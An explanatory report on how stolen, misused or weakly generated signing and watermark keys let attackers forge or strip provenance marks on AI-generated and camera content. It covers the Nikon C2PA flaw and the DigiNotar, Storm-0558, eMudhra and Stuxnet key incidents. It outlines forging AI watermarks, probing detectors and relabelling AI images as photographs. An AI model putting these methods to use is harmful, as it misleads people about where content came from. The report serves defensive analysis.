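# How stolen keys and model weights can be used to forge AI provenance and attribution

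## What are the marks of accountability, and which secret does each rest on?

Content provenance is where a piece of content came from and what people or programs did to it afterwards. Attribution is naming the person, device or AI model that made it. Camera makers, newsrooms and AI companies now attach marks to content so that software can check both. The main marks are digital signatures, certificates and watermarks (hidden patterns in text, images, audio or video). Each depends on a secret, usually a long random number, and anyone who obtains that secret or gets access to use it can make false content pass the check.

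In September 2025 a camera owner, Adam Horshack, got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane as though the camera had captured it. The file then passed validation. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) described it as an exact digital copy of the AI image, so it was not a photograph of a screen. Horshack had shown the same weakness earlier that month with a cruder test image. Videomaker's *Nikon announces temporary suspension of its Authenticity Service* reported that the online checker of the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that promotes signed records of origin, passed that image as genuine. The camera signed the picture with its own valid certificate because a flaw let it treat image data from elsewhere as its own. Horshack therefore did not need to steal its key or, as heise online's *Nikon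 struggles with security problems in photo authentication* pointed out, crack its cryptography.

### Signatures, certificates and trust lists

A digital signature uses a pair of matching numbers, a signing key *k* that the owner keeps private and a public key *K* that anyone can have. To sign a file *m*, a program first computes the file's hash, H(*m*), a short digest that comes out very different if even one bit of the file changes. It then combines the hash with the signing key to produce the signature, *s* = Sign(*k*, H(*m*)), which accompanies the file. To check the file, another program recomputes H(*m*) and runs a test, Verify(*K*, H(*m*), *s*). The test succeeds only if the matching signing key produced the signature and the file has not changed since. Nobody knows a practical way to work out *k* from *K*, provided the owner generated the pair properly.

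The signature proves that somebody with the key signed the file, but doesn't identify the signer. A certificate supplies that identity. It is a statement that a certain public key belongs to a named person, device, company or website, signed by a certificate authority, an organisation whose certificates others agree to trust. Checking programs, called validators, keep a trust list of the authorities they accept. Web browsers use the same system for the padlock beside an address, a comparison heise online's *Photo news* made when explaining the Nikon affair to photographers.

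For images, audio and video, the common format is Content Credentials, which attaches a signed record of origin and editing, called a manifest, to a file under the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of these methods, describes how a validator checks a file. The validator looks for a signed manifest, checks that the signer has a valid certificate on a trust list, and compares the hash in the manifest with a fresh hash of the content. None of these steps tests whether a camera captured a real scene.

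Every link in this chain has a signing key, and a thief can do more with a key from higher up. A thief who steals one camera's key can sign as that camera, while one who steals a certificate authority's key can issue new certificates in the name of cameras, newspapers or AI companies that never requested them.

Validators also distinguish between "valid" and "trusted" credentials. C2PA (2025) uses "trusted" for a credential whose signer is on a known trust list. Anyone can produce a valid signature by generating a key pair and writing their own certificate for it. Only the trust list separates such a credential from one that a recognised company issued.

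The remedy for a compromised key or certificate is revocation, a public notice that others should no longer trust it. Nikon eventually revoked all of its C2PA certificates and, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, said that credentials already attached to images could no longer serve as proof of provenance. But revocation works only if validators check for it, and Horshack showed that other validation sites still accepted the false images after Nikon had acted.

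Revoking a key stolen in March should not invalidate signatures made in January. The date written in the file cannot prove when a signature was made, because whoever holds the key can write any date. A trusted timestamp provides better evidence. An independent server receives the hash of the data, adds the current time and signs both with its own key, which shows that the data existed by then. A thief who signs something today cannot obtain a timestamp for last January without also compromising the timestamp server.

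### The marks on AI output

AI companies can sign the files their models produce, watermark the output, or keep a record of it.

Signed Content Credentials rest on the company's secret signing key. Young and colleagues found that such keys are strongly protected in data centres, but considered the most important layer of protection to be the administrators, who have reason to run the service properly and can be trusted to do so. On an ordinary personal computer, the owner is the administrator and can alter any program that runs there, including the one that writes the manifest.

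A watermark sits in the content itself. OpenAI describes how its text watermark, textGrain, works. At each step, a language model assigns a likelihood to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The watermarking system prepares several adjusted versions of those likelihoods, which average out to the originals. A secret watermark key selects one version, and the model picks a token at random using its likelihoods. If two words are equally likely, one version might make the odds 80 to 20 and another 20 to 80. Over many passages each word still appears about half the time, so a reader sees nothing unusual. A detector with the key can work out which word was favoured at each step and count how often the text uses it.

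The same key therefore both makes and detects this kind of watermark, whereas a signature can be verified with a public key that cannot be used to forge one. Anyone who runs the watermark detector holds the secret that a forger wants. A company can keep the key on its own servers and let outsiders submit content, but Young and colleagues warn that attackers may learn enough from repeated queries to reverse-engineer a watermark. They recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before anyone opens a detector to the public. The method itself need not stay secret. OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open-source technology, which makes sense only if security depends on keeping the key secret.

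Finally, a provider can keep a verbatim log of its output or a store of fingerprints, which are short codes computed from how an image looks or a recording sounds, so that a recompressed copy still matches. Neither method uses a key, but the database needs guarding because an attacker who can write to it can add or delete entries. Two different pictures can also share a fingerprint, by accident or by design, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person review possible matches.

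| Mark | Secret | Usual holder | What a positive check proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content Credential | Signing key | AI company, camera or editing program | That key signed this exact content and record |
| Certificate | Certificate authority's signing key | Certificate authority | The authority tied a public key to a named holder |
| Trusted timestamp | Timestamp server's signing key | Operator of the server | The data existed by the stated time |
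| Watermark | Watermark key | AI provider, and whoever runs the detector | The pattern is present, so the provider's system probably processed the content |
| Fingerprint or log | No key, but control of the database | AI provider | The content matches or resembles something on record |

These proofs establish less than most people would assume, and they all depend on the secret still being safe. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a survey by researchers at Tencent, separates the questions of whether content is synthetic, which system produced it and whether the record of its production deserves trust. A positive watermark check is evidence of who processed the content, but little evidence of who wrote it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) noted that human-written text can carry the mark of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, after Claude has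 only proofread or translated it.

A signed manifest can also omit the fact that an image is AI-generated. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 AI images, watermarked them, and then signed them with manifests that described ordinary editing and left out the field for AI origin, which the C2PA standard does not require signers to fill in. Each file then carried a valid credential suggesting human work and a watermark in its pixels indicating AI. They had issued the certificates themselves, so a validator using the official trust list would have no reason to call these files trusted, but a recognised signer could leave out the same field.

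### Forgery, removal and the routes to a forged mark

Forgery means giving content a valid mark that its supposed source never applied, while removal means destroying a genuine mark. Text watermark researchers often call these spoofing and scrubbing, as in *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* (2025).

Removing a mark seldom requires a secret. A screenshot discards a Content Credential, and heavy paraphrasing can weaken a text watermark until it can no longer be detected. Young and colleagues consider it technically infeasible to make marks "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as a Californian law requires. Removal makes files harder to trace, but OpenAI and Anthropic both warn users not to draw conclusions from a missing mark. People do act on positive results, and forgery makes those less reliable. An attacker can also combine removal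 with forgery. In one of the Microsoft scenarios, the attacker strips the marks from an AI image and signs it as a camera photograph, using a certificate stolen from someone's device.

That scenario involves copying the key, the most familiar route to forgery. A copied signing key works anywhere, and the owner may not notice the theft because the original stays in place. The validator gives a warning only if someone has discovered and reported the theft. A copied watermark key is just as portable, and an intruder in a provider's cloud systems might find either kind.

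Horshack's pug shows how someone can use a key without copying it. Companies often keep valuable keys in a hardware security module, a device that uses a key on request but is designed never to release it, and many phones and computers have a small chip for the same purpose. This stops copying but does much less against an attacker who controls whatever sends the requests. Young and colleagues describe the protections that stop an unauthorised application from using a key as "very limited" on most platforms. Security engineers use the term "signing oracle" for a system that an attacker can get to sign data of the attacker's choice. Access to such a system is nearly as good as having the key, for as long as the access lasts.

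An attacker can also guess a key if its owner generated it badly. Nemecek and colleagues signed their images with a common type of key, which is one of roughly 10^77 possible numbers, far too many for anyone to try. But guessing is impractical only if the key was chosen at random. If a faulty generator could produce only four billion different keys, an attacker can generate them all, compute the public key for each and look for the one that matches. This doesn't require the owner to lose or leak anything, so nothing alerts them to the attack.

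The last route needs no key. A watermark is a pattern in content that the provider hands out freely, so an attacker may be able to collect enough marked samples to imitate it, or to copy the pattern from one image to another. Young and colleagues judge copying difficult but possible, especially with machine learning. These attacks don't work against a secure signature, because each signature depends on the hash of its own file and collecting genuine examples doesn't help an attacker make a new one. Signatures are therefore much stronger than watermarks in this respect, and Young and colleagues' comparison of the methods lists signed provenance as resistant to forgery and watermarks on their own as not.

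None of these routes covers human prose that Claude has proofread. The mark is genuine because Claude did process the text, but it may still mislead readers about who wrote the text.

### What a forged mark does

A forged mark makes a fake more credible. For example, an invented photograph with a camera's signature looks like evidence. A forged mark may also deceive people more about the source than the content. Someone who imitates a company's watermark in harmful text can make it look as if that company's model wrote it.

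A forged AI mark on a genuine photograph or recording does the opposite harm, giving anyone embarrassed by the content a technical reason to dismiss it. This harm gets less attention and may be harder to undo. Young and colleagues call these "reversal" attacks and show that one can work without forgery. An attacker makes a trivial change to a real photograph with an AI editing tool, which adds a valid mark indicating that AI modified the image. If a checker then shows only "AI", without the original picture or the edited region, it helps discredit a real event. They also note that people already use AI detector results to dismiss authentic content.

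Stolen keys add another version of this. Once a key is known to have leaked, its owner can disown an authentic statement by blaming the thief, and an honest owner struggles to prove that a statement is genuine. Revocation can also make it harder for bystanders to prove their work is genuine. Nikon's withdrawal removed the proof from the photos of every honest photographer who had used the service, as well as from Horshack's pug image.

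### Article 50 and the Code of Practice

Until recently all of this was voluntary. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. Their technical solutions must be as effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as is technically feasible. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date. A late amendment gave older systems until 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Another firm, Cobalt, says content already in circulation before August needs no mark, although the European Commission recommends adding one where feasible. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

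The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026. The code is voluntary, and signing it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, but the Commission promises in *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice on Transparency* that enforcement for signatories will concentrate on whether they adhere to it. By 18 November the Commission had counted 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the part that covers providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

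Because no single technique meets all four legal requirements, the Code generally prescribes both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens doesn't need one. Logs and fingerprints are optional and never enough alone. Signatories must also offer free means of detection, open to the public wherever the public may encounter the content, although services with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use. Signatories may restrict detectors for plain-text watermarks to verified experts, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, because the results are less reliable.

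The Code covers the secrets themselves only briefly. Providers must sign and time-stamp the metadata, use their certificates securely and keep the private keys confidential, "except in circumstances where the deployment context does not permit" it, for example when the AI system runs on the user's own machine. The exception is understandable, because a key shipped inside a program on someone else's computer is hard to keep secret. But it applies in the setting where Young and colleagues found protection weakest, and a signature from such a system is weak proof of who made something.

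There is no equivalent sentence for watermark keys. Providers must assess how well their marks withstand copying, removal and modification, including whether a checker can tell that someone has altered a mark to misrepresent the origin of content. They must also protect access to a detector where open access would endanger the marking method. Query rate limits, an ordinary defence against people who probe a detector, are only "encouraged". A provider that retires a detector must replace it with one that still recognises older marks. This is sensible for honest content, but a provider whose watermark key leaks cannot simply stop recognising marks made with that key.

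### What the AI companies deploy now

OpenAI has attached Content Credentials to images since 2024. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026) announced in May 2026 that images would also carry SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, and OpenAI extended SynthID to audio in July. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA among Google's other SynthID partners. ChatGPT's text carries the textGrain watermark only in the EU, but customers who build on OpenAI's models can switch it on anywhere. In OpenAI's tests, at a setting that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked text, the textGrain watermark was detected in 69% of Spanish samples and 42% of Romanian ones before any strengthening.

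OpenAI uses two marks on images so that each can cover for the other. Metadata holds more detail but is easily lost, while a watermark holds little but tends to survive a screenshot. This is a good defense against removal, but not against forgery. OpenAI's public checker reports that the company's tools likely processed a file if it finds either a trusted credential or a SynthID mark, so a forger needs only the easier of the two. Checking the marks against each other would help somewhat. A sample result in OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, lists the two findings separately, showing a trusted OpenAI credential and no watermark, and a careful user could treat such a mismatch as a warning. Nemecek and colleagues automated a similar comparison and classified all 3,500 of their test images correctly, but the images had undergone only recompression, cropping and simulated screenshots,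 not attempts to forge the watermark.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to marking the output of supported models worldwide, with watermarks in text and Content Credentials on image files and other supported types. The law requires marking in a smaller area. Claude models launched since 2 August 2026 have marked their output from the start, and Anthropic has been adding marking to earlier models. Anyone can use the free tool described in *Check if a file was made with Claude*, but it reads only Content Credentials. To check text, an organisation has to apply for access to a separate detector, now in private preview for regulators, media, researchers and some business customers.

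Claude's text also carries the watermark when customers use the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. The system that chooses the words has to apply the key or call another system that does, so each additional place where a watermarked model runs is presumably another place where someone has to guard the key.

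## What happened when keys behind website certificates and logins were compromised?

Websites and login systems relied on signing keys long before camera makers and AI companies did, so they have a longer record of key failures. In 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, used the company's own equipment to sign false certificates. In 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft key to forge logins. In October 2026, a researcher reported that anyone could calculate eight signing keys of eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, because each was a number below 256.

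### DigiNotar, 2011

A browser generally accepts a website's certificate if it traces back to any authority on the browser's trust list. DigiNotar was on those lists, so it could issue a working certificate for google.com without Google knowing. DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration between notaries, and it normally issued certificates for websites, Dutch government services, and electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones.

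The security firm Fox-IT traced the intruder's path through DigiNotar's network in its final report, *Black Tulip* (2012). DigiNotar had split the network into 24 segments, but the firewall between them had many exceptions. The eight servers that ran its certificate authorities stood in a physically secure room, on a segment with no direct connection to the internet. The intruder broke into the public web servers on 17 June 2011 and used them to pass files in and out. Over the next twelve days the intruder took over machines on the office network, and on 1 July tunnelled through compromised machines to the certificate servers. The tunnels let the intruder see and operate the servers' desktops from outside.

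Prins (2011), *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, an interim report by Fox-IT's chief executive, had already described weaknesses that the secure room did not address. The public web servers ran outdated software, and the servers that Fox-IT examined had no antivirus protection. All the certificate servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and password gave access to all of them, and the password was weak enough to guess by trying many combinations.

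DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware security module. Fox-IT describes an intruder who used the keys there, and its summary of the findings does not mention anyone copying them out. An intruder who controlled a certificate server could issue a certificate only if the matching key was active in the module at the time. Staff activated keys with smartcards, but DigiNotar had no records of when. The exception was the card for a retail payments authority, which had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout.

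Fox-IT found indirect evidence that other keys had been active. Some of the servers had automatically issued lists of revoked certificates during the break-in, and an authority has to sign such a list with its key. Staff had apparently left these keys switched on so that routine jobs could run, so anyone in control of the server could have the hardware sign with them too. Prins also reported a script on one server, written in a language specific to certificate software, for having the authority sign certificates that someone had requested earlier.

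The intruder first tried to create false certificates on 2 July and first succeeded on 10 July. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates under 53 different names and called the list incomplete. They included certificates for Google, Skype, Facebook, Microsoft's update service, the Tor anonymity network and the CIA. Of the 531, 187 carried the names of other certificate authorities. If those had worked as authority certificates, the intruder could have kept issuing certificates without DigiNotar's servers, but Prins believed they were ordinary certificates that only carried the authorities' names.

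DigiNotar noticed the problem fairly quickly. A routine daily check on 19 July found 128 false certificates, and the company revoked them immediately. It found another 129 the next day and revoked 75 more on 27 July. On 28 July it found evidence that people had been checking the status of false certificates from internet addresses in Iran, which should have suggested that the certificates were already in use. Still, by the end of the month the company thought it had contained the intrusion.

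DigiNotar had missed at least one of the 26 certificates that covered Google's services. That certificate's serial number did not appear in DigiNotar's records, so nobody could have found it by searching them. The system for checking revocation made this worse. A browser could send a certificate's serial number to DigiNotar's server to check whether the certificate was still good. Under the usual rules, the server returned "revoked" only for numbers on its list of revoked certificates and "good" for all others, including unknown numbers. A forged certificate that had left no record therefore passed the check. On 1 September, after Fox-IT had arrived, the server began returning "revoked" for every unknown number.

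Those same queries later showed who the victims were. They rose sharply on 4 August and continued until DigiNotar revoked the certificate on the evening of 29 August. Fox-IT counted 298,140 different internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. A year earlier, Prins had put the Iranian share above 99%. Most of the other addresses sampled belonged to proxies and similar services that hide a user's location, so the Iranian share of actual users was probably higher than 95%. The total only roughly estimates the number of people, because an office can share one address, one person can use several, and some old browsers never sent the query.

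Fox-IT thought the attackers had most likely planted false entries in the servers that translate website names into network addresses. People who typed in a Google address then reached the attackers' machine, which presented the DigiNotar certificate, and most browsers accepted it. The attackers could read the traffic or collect passwords. They could also copy login cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in. Prins warned that a copied cookie would give them access to a victim's mailbox, including old messages.

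At the end of August, one browser, Chrome, showed a user in Iran a warning about Google's certificate, and the user posted about it on a Google forum. By then the certificate was about seven weeks old, and the attackers had been using it on a large scale for more than three weeks.

DigiNotar ended as a certificate authority mostly because nobody could determine how many false certificates had been issued. The logs were on servers that the intruder controlled, and Fox-IT found that someone had tampered with the logs and deleted or altered database records. A suspicious entry could still suggest that something had happened, but the lack of one could not rule it out. Investigators also found unexplained serial numbers on several servers, including the one for government certificates and legally binding signatures. They could not establish whether these belonged to false certificates or were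 harmless leftovers.

The software may also have been able to produce a false certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one, differing only in the public key and its identifier. Fox-IT concluded that nobody could still rely on any certificate from the affected authorities. All the certificates had to be revoked, including those with no proof of misuse, and the authorities had to be removed from trust lists. The Dutch state put its own director in charge of operations on 3 September, and a court declared the company bankrupt later that month.

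### Storm-0558, 2023

Login systems use signatures in a similar way. After a user signs in, an identity server issues a token, which is a short signed message that names the user. Other services accept the token instead of requiring the password again. Someone with the signing key can forge a token for any user the key covers without knowing that user's password.

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a compromised Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read email on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), counted 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts among the victims. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, were among those affected. The group downloaded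 about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The key dated from 2016 and should not have worked on any of the government mailboxes, because it belonged to Microsoft's identity system for consumers, such as people with a personal Outlook.com address. Businesses and governments had a separate system with its own signing keys.

A business mail server that receives a token *m* with signature *s* should therefore check that Verify(*K*, H(*m*), *s*) succeeds for one of Microsoft's public keys *K*, and that *K* is a key for business accounts. Exchange Online checked only the signature. In *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), Microsoft explained that in 2018 it began publishing the public keys of its consumer and business systems in one place, because customers wanted applications that worked with both. It updated the documentation to explain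 which keys to accept for which accounts, but the software library that developers used to check tokens still verified only the signature. When the mail system switched to the shared list in 2022, its developers assumed that the library performed both checks.

Storm-0558 needed both the stolen key and this mistake to be able to open practically any mailbox on Exchange Online. The key alone would have let it forge logins only to consumer mail, and without the key it could not have signed a token. Microsoft does not know when the group discovered that a consumer key worked on business accounts, but suspects it was by trial and error.

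Microsoft had planned to retire the stolen key in March 2021, which would presumably have made it useless to the thieves, however they had obtained it. But staff still replaced consumer keys by hand, and the company stopped replacing them altogether after that process contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021. According to the Board, no automated system alerted staff to the age of active keys.

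The State Department, not Microsoft, first noticed signs of the forgery. On 15 June 2023 the department's security team saw unusual access to its mail systems, and the next day a rule the team had written, known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi", produced several alerts. The rule searched a log of which mailbox items someone had opened. At the time, Microsoft offered this log only with a more expensive licence, which the department had. The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the team investigated and called Microsoft on 16 June. Investigators traced the access back to 15 May, but the logs usually covered only 30 days, so it may have begun earlier.

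Microsoft first assumed that the attackers had stolen passwords or broken into someone's device, the usual explanations for a hacked mailbox. It did not realise until 26 June that the tokens carried a valid Microsoft signature but had not come from Microsoft's identity system. In the Board's chronology, Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, two days before this discovery, and it is not clear how the dates fit together. A token forged with a stolen key has a valid signature, so investigators can recognise the forgery only from other evidence, such as the absence of any record that the real system issued it.

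Invalidating the key seems to have caused little disruption. Microsoft ran both the system that signed the tokens and the mail service that checked them, so it could stop accepting the key and clear stored data that would have kept old tokens working. Almost immediately, it saw Storm-0558 turn to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes, which it took as a sign that the fix had worked. Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, and notifying them was slower, continuing for weeks with what the Board called "varying degrees of success".

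How the key got out remains unknown. In September 2023 Microsoft published what it called the most probable mechanism, though it no longer had logs that would prove it. In Microsoft's account, a consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a crash dump, a copy of the program's memory for engineers to examine. A software fault left the key in the dump. Staff then moved the file from the isolated network to one connected to the internet, where Storm-0558 could have reached it through an engineer's hacked account.

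On 12 March 2024, Microsoft added a correction to the post saying it had never found a crash dump containing the key. This left its explanation plausible but without its only piece of physical evidence. Microsoft's leading hypothesis was still that operational errors had let the key out of the secure environment and that the group had reached it through the engineer's account. The Board found that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including an insider who took the key when it was made and an attacker with a quantum computer, and was still investigating nine months later. It had told the Board in November 2023 that the September post was wrong, but corrected the post only after the Board had repeatedly asked about it.

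Some evidence supports the explanation that the key was stolen through a hacked account. Storm-0558 got into Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. The group had compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft bought in 2020, and Microsoft then gave that engineer access to its network from the same device. During the intrusion, the group looked for documents about identity systems. But Microsoft links the two intrusions mainly because it knows of no other intrusion by this group. Because Microsoft cannot say how the key was stolen, it cannot rule out that other keys were stolen the same way. The Board considered that possibility unresolved.

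### eMudhra, 2026

On 17 October 2026 a researcher known as Wayne reported eight eMudhra keys that, unlike those at DigiNotar and Microsoft, could be obtained without a break-in. The keys belonged to intermediate certificate authorities, six for websites and two for signing software. A certificate authority seldom uses its most important key, the root, for everyday work. It uses the root to sign certificates for intermediate authorities, which then sign certificates for customers. A browser that trusts the root also trusts the intermediates.

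These were elliptic-curve keys, a common modern type. The private key is a whole number *d*, and the public key is the point *d* × *G* on a curve. *G* is a fixed starting point that everyone uses, and "×" means adding up *d* copies of *G* using the curve's rules for addition. Computing *d* × *G* is easy, but recovering *d* from the result is impractical when *d* is large and random. For the curve eMudhra used, *d* has about 10^115 possible values.

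eMudhra's eight values were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. To recover them, Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, simply computed 1 × *G*, 2 × *G*, 3 × *G* and so on, and compared each result with the public key in the certificate. With at most 255 steps per key, all eight took his laptop less than a second. An AI agent later did the same from a single prompt, according to Otto (2026), in *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys*. The certificates looked normal because the point for *d* = 4 is as valid as any other, so only someone who tried small numbers would have noticed.

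The mistake happened on 30 April 2025, when eMudhra created 24 intermediates at a key ceremony, the formal procedure in which a certificate authority generates important keys. eMudhra told Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that the ceremony's script was faulty. *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (Markovic, 2026) reported that the script produced a second, weak set of keys with labels similar to those of the proper keys. eMudhra then published certificates containing the weak keys. In May 2025 another certificate authority, Sectigo, signed certificates for the same eight keys, so software that trusted Sectigo's root but not eMudhra's accepted them too. *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026) noted that eMudhra had hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate, so a fuller explanation may follow.

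During the following 17 months, anyone who looked at one of the certificates could have worked out its key and used it to issue a certificate for any website. When a key is stolen, investigators can try to find out who broke in and when, but in this case, as Helme pointed out, there was no theft to investigate.

eMudhra said it knew of no misuse and that the eight intermediates had never issued a customer certificate. India's computer emergency response team had also seen no malicious use by 21 October. By default, Chrome accepts a website certificate only if it appears in public certificate logs. No certificate from these intermediates ever did, so Chrome would have rejected a forged one. But plenty of other software does not check the logs, and the logs don't provide comparable assurance about the two intermediates for signing software.

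Wayne showed that he had the keys, without revealing them, by using each one to sign the message "We have a problem here - Wayne". Chrome blocked the certificates that evening and Firefox a few hours later. eMudhra revoked them on 18 October, Apple blocked them on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th. Mozilla's Dennis Jackson made the incident public the same day. By then several other people had recovered the keys, and some had said so publicly.

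Revocation protected other software much less. Jackson's *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website he set up for the incident, warned that many programs never use revocation information and needed an update to stop trusting the certificates. Helme listed common download tools, programming languages and package managers that by default rely on a trust list stored on the machine and check neither revocation nor the public logs. He was particularly worried about automatic updaters and the servers that companies use to build software. An attacker with a forged certificate could send malicious code to a build server, which may hold signing keys, so one compromised key could lead to the theft of others.

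Apple blocked the certificates for Safari and Mail on 19 October, but command-line tools on the same Macs remained exposed because they used a separate trust list and did not check revocation. Apple fixed the tools on 9 November, more than three weeks after Wayne's report, according to anoni.net's *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026).

Blocking the eight intermediates inconvenienced nobody, since they had no customers. But Mozilla and Google also removed the root above them, and eMudhra estimated that customers would have to replace about 30,000 certificates. The company's shares fell 40% in the two days after the disclosure, and on 22 October it announced that it would leave the website certificate business. The chairman blamed rising costs and free competitors, and complained that social media had given the incident attention out of proportion to the unit's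 place in the company.

Browser makers also asked how eMudhra had handled its other keys. On 7 November, eMudhra revoked another eight intermediates from the same ceremony, although their keys were not weak. It admitted in its incident report, which anoni.net summarised, that the material for all 16 keys had passed through the memory of an ordinary program outside the hardware security module. It could no longer show that it had followed its own rules for moving keys, though there is no evidence that anyone copied the keys. eMudhra gave "cessation of operation" as the reason for the new revocations. Someone asked on Mozilla's public incident ticket why it had not given key compromise as the reason, and eMudhra had not replied by 14 November.

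The Chrome Root Program, which manages Chrome's trust list, announced in *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* that it would restrict the company's remaining root too. It said eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the risk was limited to the weak keys. Chrome would reject certificates first logged after 16 November 2026 but keep accepting older ones, which gave honest customers more time to move than removing the root would have. Whoever holds eMudhra's keys cannot evade the cutoff by backdating a certificate, because the date comes from the public logs.

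### The cases compared

| | DigiNotar, 2011 | Storm-0558, 2023 | eMudhra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Signing keys of a certificate authority | Microsoft's signing key for consumer logins | Signing keys of eight intermediate authorities |
| Route to the secret | Intruder controlled the servers that sent requests to the key hardware | Group obtained the key by unknown means | Anyone could calculate the keys from public certificates |
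| Known forgeries | At least 531 certificates | Login tokens for business and personal mail | None, apart from researchers' demonstrations |
| Known damage | Interception of traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses | Break-ins at 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | No known victims |
| Who noticed | DigiNotar found most certificates; a user in Iran exposed the one in use | The State Department | An independent researcher |
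| Time to detection | 9 days for the first certificates, about 7 weeks for the one in use | One month from the first known use; unknown from the theft | More than 17 months |
| Effect of revocation | All certificates from the affected authorities lost their value | Little reported disruption | About 30,000 certificates to replace |

The time to detection is a poor guide to the damage. eMudhra's keys were exposed for more than 17 months without any known victim, while the attackers in Iran intercepted some 300,000 connections in less than four weeks. The damage depended more on whether someone who wanted to misuse the key had it and could intercept traffic between the victims and the real service.

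In each case, someone outside the company that owned the key raised the decisive alarm. DigiNotar deserves some credit for its routine check, but the check missed the certificate that did the harm. None of the three companies could fully establish what had happened. DigiNotar could not list its false certificates, Microsoft could not explain the theft, and eMudhra cannot know who else tried small numbers. At the two certificate authorities, this uncertainty harmed honest customers more than the known forgeries did, because browser makers had to withdraw trust from certificates that were probably fine.

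Forged Content Credentials may be harder to notice than forged certificates or login tokens. The attack in Iran left a record because browsers contacted DigiNotar to check the false certificate, and Storm-0558 had to present its tokens to a mail server that kept logs. A validator can check a signed photograph on the viewer's computer without contacting the signer, so a camera maker or AI company whose key has been stolen might have no such record.

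## What happened when software-signing keys were stolen?

Software companies sign programs in much the same way as cameras sign photographs, and both kinds of signature have to last. A website certificate matters only during a live connection, and a browser rejects it once it expires. A signed program may run on a computer with no internet connection years after the company's certificate has expired. Windows therefore generally accepts an old signature if a trusted timestamp shows that it was made while the certificate was valid. Signed photographs in an archive need trusted timestamps for the same reason.

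Key owners also have little idea where their signatures are used. In *Certified Malware*, a 2017 study of signed malicious programs, Kim, Kwon and Dumitras pointed out that researchers can collect website certificates by scanning the internet. But there is no official list of software-signing certificates, or even of the organisations that can issue them. A company may learn that its key was stolen only when someone finds a malicious program signed with it.

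### Stuxnet, 2010

Stuxnet was a computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It included drivers, which are programs that run in the core of the operating system and can hide other files from the user. The drivers carried valid signatures from Realtek and later JMicron, two Taiwanese hardware makers that had nothing to do with the worm.

An early version of Stuxnet from June 2009 had an unsigned driver. A timeline from the University of Texas at Austin dates the first Realtek signature to 25 January 2010. Internal dates suggest that one of the signed drivers was a year old by then, and Chappell, in *The MRXCLS.SYS Malware Loader*, would not be surprised if signing had to wait for a stolen certificate. A Belarusian antivirus company reported the worm on 17 June, nearly five months after the first signature. VeriSign, the certificate authority, revoked Realtek's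 certificate on 16 July, and a driver with JMicron's signature appeared the next day.

eWeek's *Malware Stealing Digital Certificates Raises Security Concerns* reports that Realtek's certificate had already expired in June. JMicron's was valid for another two years. The antivirus company F-Secure found the new driver very similar to the old ones, so the attackers had needed to change little more than the key after the revocation. How they got either key is uncertain. F-Secure passed on the observation that both companies had offices in the same science park, which is suggestive but weak evidence. Kim and colleagues thought the attackers had probably broken into the companies' networks.

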